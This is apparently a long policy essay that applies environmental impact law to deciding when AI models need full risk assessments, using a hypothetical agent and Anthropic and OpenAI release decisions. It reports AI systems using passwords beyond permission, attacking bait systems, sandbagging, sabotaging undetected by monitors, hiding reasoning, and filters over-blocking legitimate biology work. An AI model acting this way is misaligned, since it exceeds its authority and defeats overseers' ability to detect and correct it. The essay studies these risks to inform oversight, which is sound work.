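The Glacier Bay and Santa Susana cases might turn out differently today, because the Council on Environmental Quality has removed its regulations and the ten factors are no longer in force. An agency may keep something like the "highly uncertain" factor in its own procedures, so anyone who wants to rely on the factor has to check that agency's procedures.

Courts may also examine an agency's reasons less closely after *Seven County*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after writing a full statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Court held that the statement did not also have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

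The decision therefore concerned the contents of a full statement. It did not settle how closely a court should review an agency's choice not to write one, or what an agency must do if a short assessment leaves the effect unknown. Lower courts may well extend the same deference to those choices, since deciding whether an effect is significant also takes expertise. But a court that defers to the judgements in a 3,600-page study has much more reasoning to examine than a court reviewing a short finding, such as the three-and-a-half-page one at Santa Susana.

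In *Seven County*, Justice Kavanaugh argued for narrower review because agencies facing aggressive courts write ever longer environmental impact statements to protect themselves, and projects become slower and more expensive or never happen. Judges are also poorly placed to decide when scientific uncertainty is too high.

Later events at Glacier Bay give this argument some support. After several years of litigation and study, the Park Service completed the full statement, and the National Park Service's *Glacier Bay Vessel Plan Final EIS Released* announced that summer numbers of cruise ships and private vessels could increase after all. The case shows that an order to assess may delay a project for years and still end in approval. That does not make the study pointless, because officials who know what the ships do can set better conditions for them.

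Santa Susana is a good argument against courts simply deferring to agencies. Deference makes sense when officials have used their expertise, but there the Department of Energy went ahead after the Environmental Protection Agency had told it that its survey was inadequate. A court that deferred to the Department would have accepted one federal agency's judgment over another's detailed objections. An agency that wants to finish a project also has an interest in finding it harmless. Narrow review makes it easier for the agency to act on that interest, which is especially worrying when the harm would be hard to undo.

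The case against is stronger for AI. A federal agency knows that someone may sue. When a private company decides that its own model needs no further study, the decision will rarely reach a court, so there may be nobody to correct a mistake before the model is in use. Kavanaugh's concerns still matter in designing a trigger. A clear rule with a short written explanation would prevent much of the delay he described without leaving the whole decision to the developer.

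### The four rules applied to Tern

None of these rules was written for software, but we can apply them to Tern by treating its serious violations as environmental damage. The table covers Tern's two hazards. The evidence on passwords is inconclusive. For break-ins, suppose Tern's failure on the practice machine was convincing enough to rule out the hazard.

| Rule | Using passwords without permission | Breaking into other companies' computers |
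|---|---|---|
| The 1978 factor, as Reinhardt applied it | Full assessment required. The size of the harm is unknown, and more work before release could reduce the doubt. | Not required. The tests give convincing reasons to expect no significant harm. |
| The 2023 statute, in FindLaw | Short assessment required. A full one follows if the reviewer finds a significant effect reasonably foreseeable. The text does not settle what happens if the answer is still unknown. | Not required. The short assessment can explain why no significant effect is foreseeable. |
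| The test for assessment in Waddenzee, from the European Court of Justice | Full assessment required. The 300 clean runs cannot exclude serious violations. | Not required. The tests are objective information that excludes the hazard. |
| Preston's conditions in Telstra, as Bateman and Cashmere describe them | Probably required, as a proportionate precaution. Similar models have exceeded their authority, and the company cannot show that the threat is negligible. | Not required. There is no evidence that Tern poses this threat. |

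The entry for Telstra is only "probably" because the damage has to be serious or irreversible. Nobody can take back confidential data that Tern has sent to a stranger, but a customer can change a password that Tern has misused, so the reviewer would need to know what the passwords protect.

All four rules allow a short finding on the break-in hazard, so even the European test doesn't require a full assessment for every hazard. The password hazard is enough to require one for Tern under three of the four rules, though only probably under Telstra. The company can't avoid that by pointing to its good result on the break-in hazard.

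Preston's conditions and the European test would differ more on the password hazard if no model had ever exceeded its authority and the worry rested only on a general suspicion of capable machines. Preston's conditions would no longer support a full assessment, because there would be no evidence for the threat. The European test might still require one, since a lack of past incidents doesn't rule out future ones.

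Suppose instead that the evidence of a threat is good but Tern recognises every test, so further testing would be useless. Reinhardt's reasoning is weaker here, because he relied on the Park Service's ability to find out more. The European test still requires a full assessment. Preston's conditions probably do too, because scientists have no practical way to reduce the uncertainty and the company can't prove that the threat is negligible.

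For untestable AI hazards, a reviewer would do well to combine the Australian and European rules. The reviewer can use Preston's demand for evidence of a threat to decide which hazards count. This is close to requiring a described mechanism and at least one other kind of evidence, so a frightening story alone would not trigger an expensive study. Once a hazard counts, the reviewer can apply the European test and order a full assessment unless objective information rules out the hazard at the tolerable rate. The reviewer would leave out the European test for permission, so an assessment that ended in doubt would not automatically stop the system.

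Many capable agents would currently fail this rule, but it does reward a company for producing better evidence or designing a safer product. Tern's company could still get a short finding on the password hazard if it blocked Tern's access to passwords and showed that the restriction worked, which would probably be cheaper than writing 300,000 tasks.

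## Weighing possible harm against the cost of assessing

Tern's company set its own tolerable rate at ten serious violations a year without explaining how it chose that number. A sensible rate depends on how bad the harm would be and what a full assessment would cost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an afternoon's work does not justify a study costing millions of dollars, but the same chance of an epidemic might.

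### Spent nuclear fuel with nowhere to go

A dispute about nuclear waste shows why a short finding has to cover both probability and severity. The US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel deep underground. In 1984 the NRC, which licenses nuclear plants, predicted that a repository would open by 2007–2009, and in 1990 it moved the date to 2025. By 2010 the government was giving up on its chosen site, Yucca Mountain, and the NRC predicted only that a repository would be ready "when necessary". It also found that plants could safely store the fuel for 60 years after their licences ended, up from 30.

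In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) threw out both findings. The NRC had claimed "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open in time. That left a real chance that it wouldn't, and the NRC had not examined the environmental effects of leaving the spent fuel at the plants permanently. Sentelle held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero.

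The two sides also argued about fires, which can start if the water in a storage pool no longer covers the fuel. The challengers said that the NRC had to write a full statement unless the risk was "remote and speculative". The NRC replied that fires were so unlikely that it did not need to study their effects. Sentelle disagreed with both. He said that a probability above zero does not by itself require a full statement, because the expected harm may still be insignificant. But the NRC could not know whether the expected harm was insignificant until it had studied how bad a fire would be.

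The NRC's argument about leaks resembles the safety claims AI developers make. The NRC said that past leaks from the pools had negligible near-term health effects and that its inspectors would keep monitoring the pools. Sentelle answered that the earlier leaks might have been harmless through "sheer luck", and that an inspection programme is not scientific evidence that future leaks will do no damage.

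The NRC then wrote a full statement, which the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld even though the country still had no permanent solution for the waste. As in the case on frost-preventing bacteria, the court had earlier objected to a gap in the agency's reasoning and left the final judgement to the agency.

### A break-even rule

Sentelle did not explain how to compare a small probability with a large harm. A simple formula can help. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real (not the violation rate per run, as it was for Tern's tests). L is the loss if the hazard is real, r is the share of that loss the assessment would avert, C is the cost of the assessment and D is the cost of the delay. A full assessment is worth its cost when:

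p × L × r > C + D

The left side is the loss that the assessment can be expected to avert. The right side is the price, which somebody pays whether or not the hazard turns out to be real. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the break-even probability:

p = (C + D) / (L × r)

In this invented example, the loss would be $50 billion, and the assessment would avert a fifth of it, or $10 billion. The assessment costs $5 million and the delay $45 million, for a total of $50 million. The break-even probability is $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%. The next table changes one of these figures at a time.

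| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The loss is $500 million instead of $50 billion | 50% |
| The assessment would avert 2% of the loss instead of 20% | 5% |
| The assessment causes no delay | 0.05% |
| The delay costs $2 billion | about 20% |

A hazard that is 100 times as severe needs only a hundredth of the probability to justify the same study. But r also matters. If nobody could act on the results, r would be zero and no loss, however large, would justify the assessment. This is another reason to assess early, while people can still act on the results.

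A developer shouldn't do this calculation using only its own losses, because most of the $50 billion in harm would fall on other people. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion has no financial reason to count the other $49 billion, so its own break-even probability would be 25% instead of 0.5%.

Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If L were $100 trillion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 400,000, and hardly anyone can confidently say that a vague story about disaster is less likely than that. The reviewer should therefore apply the formula only to hazards that have already passed the credibility test.

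### When experts disagree by a factor of 500

For an untestable hazard, p is the hardest number to find. Suppose that in the first example, where the break-even probability is 0.5%, experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 5%. At the lowest estimate, the assessment would cost $50 million to avert an expected loss of $1 million. At the highest, it would avert an expected loss of $500 million, so the formula does not settle whether the assessment is worth its cost.

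The reviewer could average the estimates. If five experts say 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%, the mean is about 1.25%, so the reviewer would order the assessment. The mean is the right average for a reviewer who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because the expected benefit rises in proportion to p. But one expert can determine the result. Without the 5% estimate, the mean falls to about 0.3% and the reviewer would write a short finding. The median of all five estimates, 0.2%, would also lead to a short finding. Whoever picks the panel or the kind of average may therefore decide whether the reviewer orders the assessment.

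A reviewer who reasons from the worst case would take the 5% estimate and order the assessment. American environmental law once took a similar approach to severity. *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* (McChesney, 1983) describes a plan to let much larger oil tankers into Galveston Bay, a Texas estuary where millions of migratory birds spend the winter. The Army Corps of Engineers had not studied what would happen if a tanker lost its whole cargo, and the trial judge thought such a study would be guesswork. The appeals court ordered one anyway, under a rule that required agencies to describe the worst case and state its probability when they could not obtain essential information.

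The objection is that worst cases have no natural limit. McChesney asked whether the Corps would also have to study two supertankers colliding in a storm during the breeding season. She noted that project developers disliked the rule because it gave their opponents an official "horror story" to show the public. Probabilities can be exploited in the same way. If the highest estimate always determines whether an assessment is required, anyone who wants one only has to find an expert willing to give a high estimate.

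The reviewer could also seek more information before deciding. The same federal rule required agencies to obtain missing information if it was essential to the decision and the cost was not exorbitant. Suppose the reviewer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%. The average is about 2.5%, so the reviewer would order the assessment now. But if the true figure is 0.01%, that decision wastes $49 million. A quick study that reliably showed which figure was right would avoid this waste half the time, so it would be worth up to $24.5 million. Such a study is worth most when the decision is close. If the reviewer gave the 5% estimate only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the average would be almost exactly at the break-even point, and the study would be worth up to about $44 million.

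For an untestable hazard, there may be no study that could change the decision. A developer could also keep proposing one more experiment while people go on using the model. The reviewer should therefore pay for further research only if someone can name the study, the result that would change the decision, and a completion date.

If the experts still disagree on that date, the reviewer can compare the two possible mistakes. Skipping the assessment when the 5% estimate is right gives up a net benefit of $450 million. Ordering it when the 0.01% estimate is right wastes $49 million, about a ninth as much. With figures like these, the reviewer should order the assessment, provided the experts with high estimates have given reasons that others can examine.

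### Thresholds built from expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare AI companies' capability thresholds. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss from each success. It then estimates how much harm AI would add, and adjusts the result for how easily people can access the model.

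The main example is a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Without AI, cybercrime is estimated to cost the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion), divided among ten types of attack. Ransomware against large companies is assumed to account for $100 billion of this, from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. Public access to the model is assumed to add 5,000 attempts, 60% of which would succeed, adding $12 billion. Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

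| Who can use the model | Added harm a year, as Anterola and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | less than $0.01 billion |

These estimates can replace p × L in the break-even rule. With the invented costs and the 20% share from the earlier example, an assessment is worth its cost if the expected harm exceeds $250 million. The estimate for public access could be about 270 times too high and still justify an assessment. Access for approved customers barely qualifies, at $320 million. Use by the company's own staff does not qualify, but the calculation covers only people misusing a model and leaves out accidents like the break-in at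 Hugging Face.

Anterola and colleagues stress that their figures are illustrations and shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. They chose the split among the ten types of attack so that it would add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4%. The adjustments for access have no source. Replacing them would require measuring how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get round the monitoring and how well the company protects the weights. The calculation also leaves out the ways AI helps defenders, although nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably most advanced.

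The proposed threshold for hacking does not depend on these dollar figures. A model crosses it when its rate of completing the whole simulated attack is statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials set in advance. The statistical condition is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, but it does little to prevent this, because the lower bound on the completion rate is above zero after one success.

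Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the annual number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical. To set a threshold, researchers would need expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, especially with obtaining, preparing and spreading an agent. They would also need a validated test that covers the whole process and that models have not already mastered. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on expected harm and proposed a limit on the pace of progress, reached when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

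Expected harm is easiest to calculate for hazards with a long record of losses, such as ransomware. A reviewer who relied on expected harm alone would treat familiar hazards strictly and might ignore the ones nobody can measure. If nobody can estimate one of the numbers in the calculation, the reviewer should not enter zero, because the missing number is a good subject for the full assessment.

### The cost of assessing too often

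The policy writer Dean Ball argued against broad triggers in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written after the 2024 election. He criticized state laws, such as Colorado's SB 205, that would require both AI developers and ordinary businesses to assess whether their systems might disadvantage protected groups. He accepted that such assessments make some sense for a bank that trains a model on old lending records, since the records may reflect past discrimination and the bank knows exactly what the model is for.

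Ball's counterexample was a dentist who tries a general-purpose model on routine paperwork. Within a minute it has also designed a new pricing system for her practice. The law would require her to describe the intended uses before adopting the model, but she can't know what it is useful for until she has tried it. He expected hundreds of thousands of businesses to face this problem and respond with cautious, centralised plans that would slow the spread of useful AI. He wanted lawmakers to exempt general-purpose models completely.

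Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a trigger aimed at the few companies that develop the most capable models. Such a trigger wouldn't cover the dentist, and these companies have the staff and test results that she lacks. Developers can't list every use of a general-purpose model either, but an assessment based on credible hazards would mostly avoid this problem. A reviewer can study how a model might misuse passwords without knowing every task that customers will give it.

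Environmental impact statements provide better evidence about cost. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that final statements issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years. This was down from 3.6 years in 2019, but only 41% met a two-year target, and fifteen statements issued between 2010 and 2024 took 13 to 14 years. The council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) gives a median length of 447 pages and a mean of 661, excluding appendices. Federal rules at the time recommended fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Those limits excluded supporting material such as summaries and lists of contributors, but even without it, about half of the 2018 statements exceeded 300 pages.

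A 2.2-year delay would be very expensive for an AI company. If it cost $2 billion, as in the last row of the break-even table, few untestable hazards would qualify for a full risk assessment.

About 99% of federal environmental reviews end without a full environmental impact statement. The reported time for a statement includes any pauses, and the Council on Environmental Quality did not try to separate delays caused by the review from those caused by funding, Congress or the applicant. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concluded from its own review and earlier studies that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. Agencies may write long statements partly to protect themselves in court, as Justice Kavanaugh argued in *Seven County*, but a private AI company will rarely have that reason.

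The reviewer should also check the company's estimate of D, because lost revenue overstates the loss to society if customers buy a competitor's product in the meantime. The reviewer should still count the loss to users who have no good substitute. The best way to reduce D is to set a deadline for the assessment and do it while the developer is still training and testing the model, so that the release doesn't have to wait.

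### Starting with cheap tests

Another way to reduce the burden of a review is to make each step depend on the last. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing a regulator can fairly demand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. European Union law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it is realistic, specific to the hazard, scientifically sound and able to detect differences in what models can do. It is necessary if any less burdensome test would be less informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what people learn from it.

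For example, three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software differ in cost and realism. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model a lot of help, including the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real targets, but passing is only weak evidence that a model would succeed against them. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, is highly realistic and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with the cheap test and require a harder one if the result is inconclusive, the model scores near the top or there are signs of higher risk. Testing would continue until evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

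The savings could be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator has 100 systems to review and that each full assessment costs $50 million, including the cost of delay. Assessing all of them would cost $5 billion. If a $100,000 test could properly clear 80 of them, the total would fall to about $1 billion.

This approach has two weaknesses for untestable hazards. The low-burden test is useful because failure is informative, but a sandbagging model can fail on purpose. There may also be no harder test to move on to. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack good methods for comparing how informative different tests are, or for weighing that against the burden. They discuss only tests, so they don't say what to do when none remain. The sensible next step then is a full assessment.

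Tern's testers could begin with a few dozen short tasks in which the permitted route is blocked and a password is accessible. If Tern used the password, they would have shown the hazard and could stop testing. If it didn't, they could move on to tasks that run overnight. If those didn't reveal the hazard either, showing that its rate is tolerable would take 300,000 different tasks, which would probably cost more than a full assessment. The company should instead begin the assessment or remove Tern's access to passwords.

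## What AI developers did when tests were inconclusive

Tern's company had to choose between a full assessment and a safer product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released real models when their tests could not rule out danger. They usually treated the model as dangerous and added safeguards. Sometimes they also studied the hazard further, but their policies did not always require this.

### Anthropic's two levels of testing

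Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, had two levels much like those in environmental law. Staff began with a preliminary assessment. They went on to a comprehensive one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description in either of two cases:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective compute.
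- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods would increase effective compute fourfold. Anthropic based the other trigger on elapsed time because it had no way to measure how much improved prompts and tools add to a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further testing.

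Comparing each update with the last fully assessed model stops a company from avoiding an assessment by splitting a large change into small steps. If each update brought a 1.5-fold increase and staff compared it only with the one before, no update would ever reach the fourfold threshold. Compared with the last assessed model, the fourth update brings about a fivefold increase and triggers the assessment. The Dutch cockle licences raised the same problem of small steps.

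These triggers are proxies that detect changes in a model. They are well suited to untestable hazards because nobody has to detect a danger first. They can still miss a change in a model's tendencies. A new version of Tern might be no more capable than the old one but more likely to use other people's passwords, and nothing would require a closer look until the six months were up.

In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even after improvements that a moderately well-resourced group could make. Staff had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and try seriously to elicit the model's capabilities, including from versions without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round.

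If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is a rule-out standard. The company would raise its safeguards from its baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), to the stricter ASL-3. It would also run a follow-up assessment, but only to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. The policy did not require staff to find out later whether the model had crossed the threshold in question.

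### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials measuring how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, sessions with expert red teams, virology problems and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

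The results were worrying but not decisive. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside red teams found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It said it was still evaluating whether they were necessary, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

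The new safeguards included classifiers, separate models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

Anthropic could respond quickly because it had begun preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them. It did so because Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. A company that waits for an inconclusive test result before building safeguards must either delay the launch or release the model without them.

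Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) explained that the company's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

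The safeguards were also not always on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The exchanges did not involve the general public, and the total doesn't show how many were dangerous. But a company that relies on safeguards because it can't show that its model is incapable has little other protection when they are off.

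In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). This makes misuse more credible, but the Opus 4 threshold describes novices, not trained scientists.

The precautions hindered some legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5, a later model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Fable 5 still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original filter stopped a lot of harmless work. A company should keep studying a hazard after adding safeguards, because otherwise it cannot tell which restrictions it can safely relax.

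### A doubt that led to a report

Anthropic handled a doubt about Claude Opus 4.6 differently. This time the threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work. A model past that threshold might be able to sabotage the company's research, so the policy would require Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6.

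This is the best precedent among Anthropic's decisions for a trigger based on doubt. The company did much of the study that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to prove that the model was dangerous or pretend that it was. The report also let METR criticise Anthropic's reasoning. Outsiders would have had much less of that reasoning to examine if the company had just added another layer of monitoring.

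### The policy of 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 has no such general commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research institute RAND had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

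Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies mainly on published Risk Reports. The table compares it with the 2024 policy and mentions the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

| | 2024 policy | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When a closer study is due | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, and when Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model |
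| What it must cover | Whether the model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold | Threats, evidence, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it |
| What happens if safety remains in doubt | Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed | No automatic step for most models |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with approval from the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create |

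Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public. It still promises to delay models that could take over its research or dramatically speed up AI progress, but only if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. It remains free to pause in other cases.

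A Risk Report covers more of a full assessment than the 2024 comprehensive assessment did, because it addresses safeguards and benefits as well as capabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 report divided its argument about misalignment into separate claims, so a critic can dispute each one. For example, it argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent serious harm.

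The new rule is a weaker trigger. Outsiders could ask whether a model had passed the fourfold mark, but only Anthropic can say what "significantly more capable" means. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi pointed out that the compute checkpoints were gone and complained that the policy had no check between finishing a model and releasing it. The analysis that must accompany a more capable model partly addresses this complaint, but Anthropic can release the model even if the published analysis leaves serious doubts.

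One of the new thresholds suits an untestable hazard particularly well. It applies once an AI system with wide access and some ability to deceive could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The developer should then make a strong argument that the system will not do this. The argument can be fairly simple at first, but should become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will.

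### Biological thresholds in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic did not treat CB-2 as crossed despite this uncertainty, and it released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, under the biological protections it had used for Fable 5.

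The 2024 policy also allowed for some uncertainty, because Anthropic had to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't show that, it had to assume the model did reach it. Under the current policy, Anthropic reports its best judgement and how confident it is, so a reader can't tell how much more doubt about Mythos 5.1 it would have taken to change the decision.

The same question came up with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored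 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were.

thezvi agreed that these results fell short of CB-2 but wanted to know what number would have reached it. A feasibility score of 5 might have been alarming, or Anthropic might have found reasons to discount it. Unless the company names the score before the exercise, nobody outside can check whether it would have acted on a worse result.

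### ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first took a similar step in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" capability threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. The following month it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology.

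In August 2026 OpenAI faced the same difficulty with hacking, at a higher threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical". A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

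OpenAI concluded from a few days of evaluations and the opinions of experts that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this conclusion was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. The company nevertheless isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, and monitored Astra's agents for risky actions, including during training. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

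OpenAI also kept testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

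On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The added tests had turned an inconclusive result into a clear one. This was possible because researchers can attack real software in isolation without hurting anyone, and a working attack is hard to dispute. Nobody can test a biological weapon that way, which helps explain why the doubt about Claude lasted much longer.

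OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI found it harder to establish whether Astra would attack something without permission. It gave Astra very difficult hacking problems and left surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

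However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to deliberately underperform, it did so undetected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI was relying on similar monitors to catch unauthorised actions after release.

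OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break security rules. That is a reasonable defence of releasing Astra instead of Sol, although Astra's good record depends partly on the monitors having detected any failures. OpenAI planned further research on methods that don't rely on the model's written reasoning. Later in September, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

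OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. A company can therefore withhold a model because of how it behaves, even if it has not crossed a new capability threshold.

### Alerts below the danger level

A company can also act before its test results cast real doubt on a model's safety. Google DeepMind sets early-warning alerts below the capability levels it considers dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model designed to reason at length, reached one of them.

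The distance between the alert and the danger level is a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on a test. Weak elicitation may make its score 10 points too low, and models tend to gain 5 points before the next test, so the company should set its alert at 65. A score of 70 does not show that the model is dangerous, but the company can no longer assume that the model will stay below 80. The company still has some time to find out more.

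Anthropic's first policy also had a margin, a sixfold buffer. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it believed the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions of the right buffer size.

That year Anthropic also introduced a checkpoint for autonomy, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do those tasks could hardly automate AI research, so Anthropic treated not reaching the checkpoint as enough to rule out the higher threshold. The checkpoint was the kind of trigger for study that a reviewer needs, because reaching it would lead to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards without automatically bringing stricter safety standards.

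Alerts only work if a test's scores rise before the danger arrives, so they don't help with a hazard that has no test. An alert based on the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now pass would always be on.

### Safeguards in place of further study

Developers added stricter safeguards to Opus 4 and Astra when they could not rule out a hazard. Only Astra's developer soon established whether the safeguards were needed. Adding safeguards can therefore protect people without revealing much more about the hazard.

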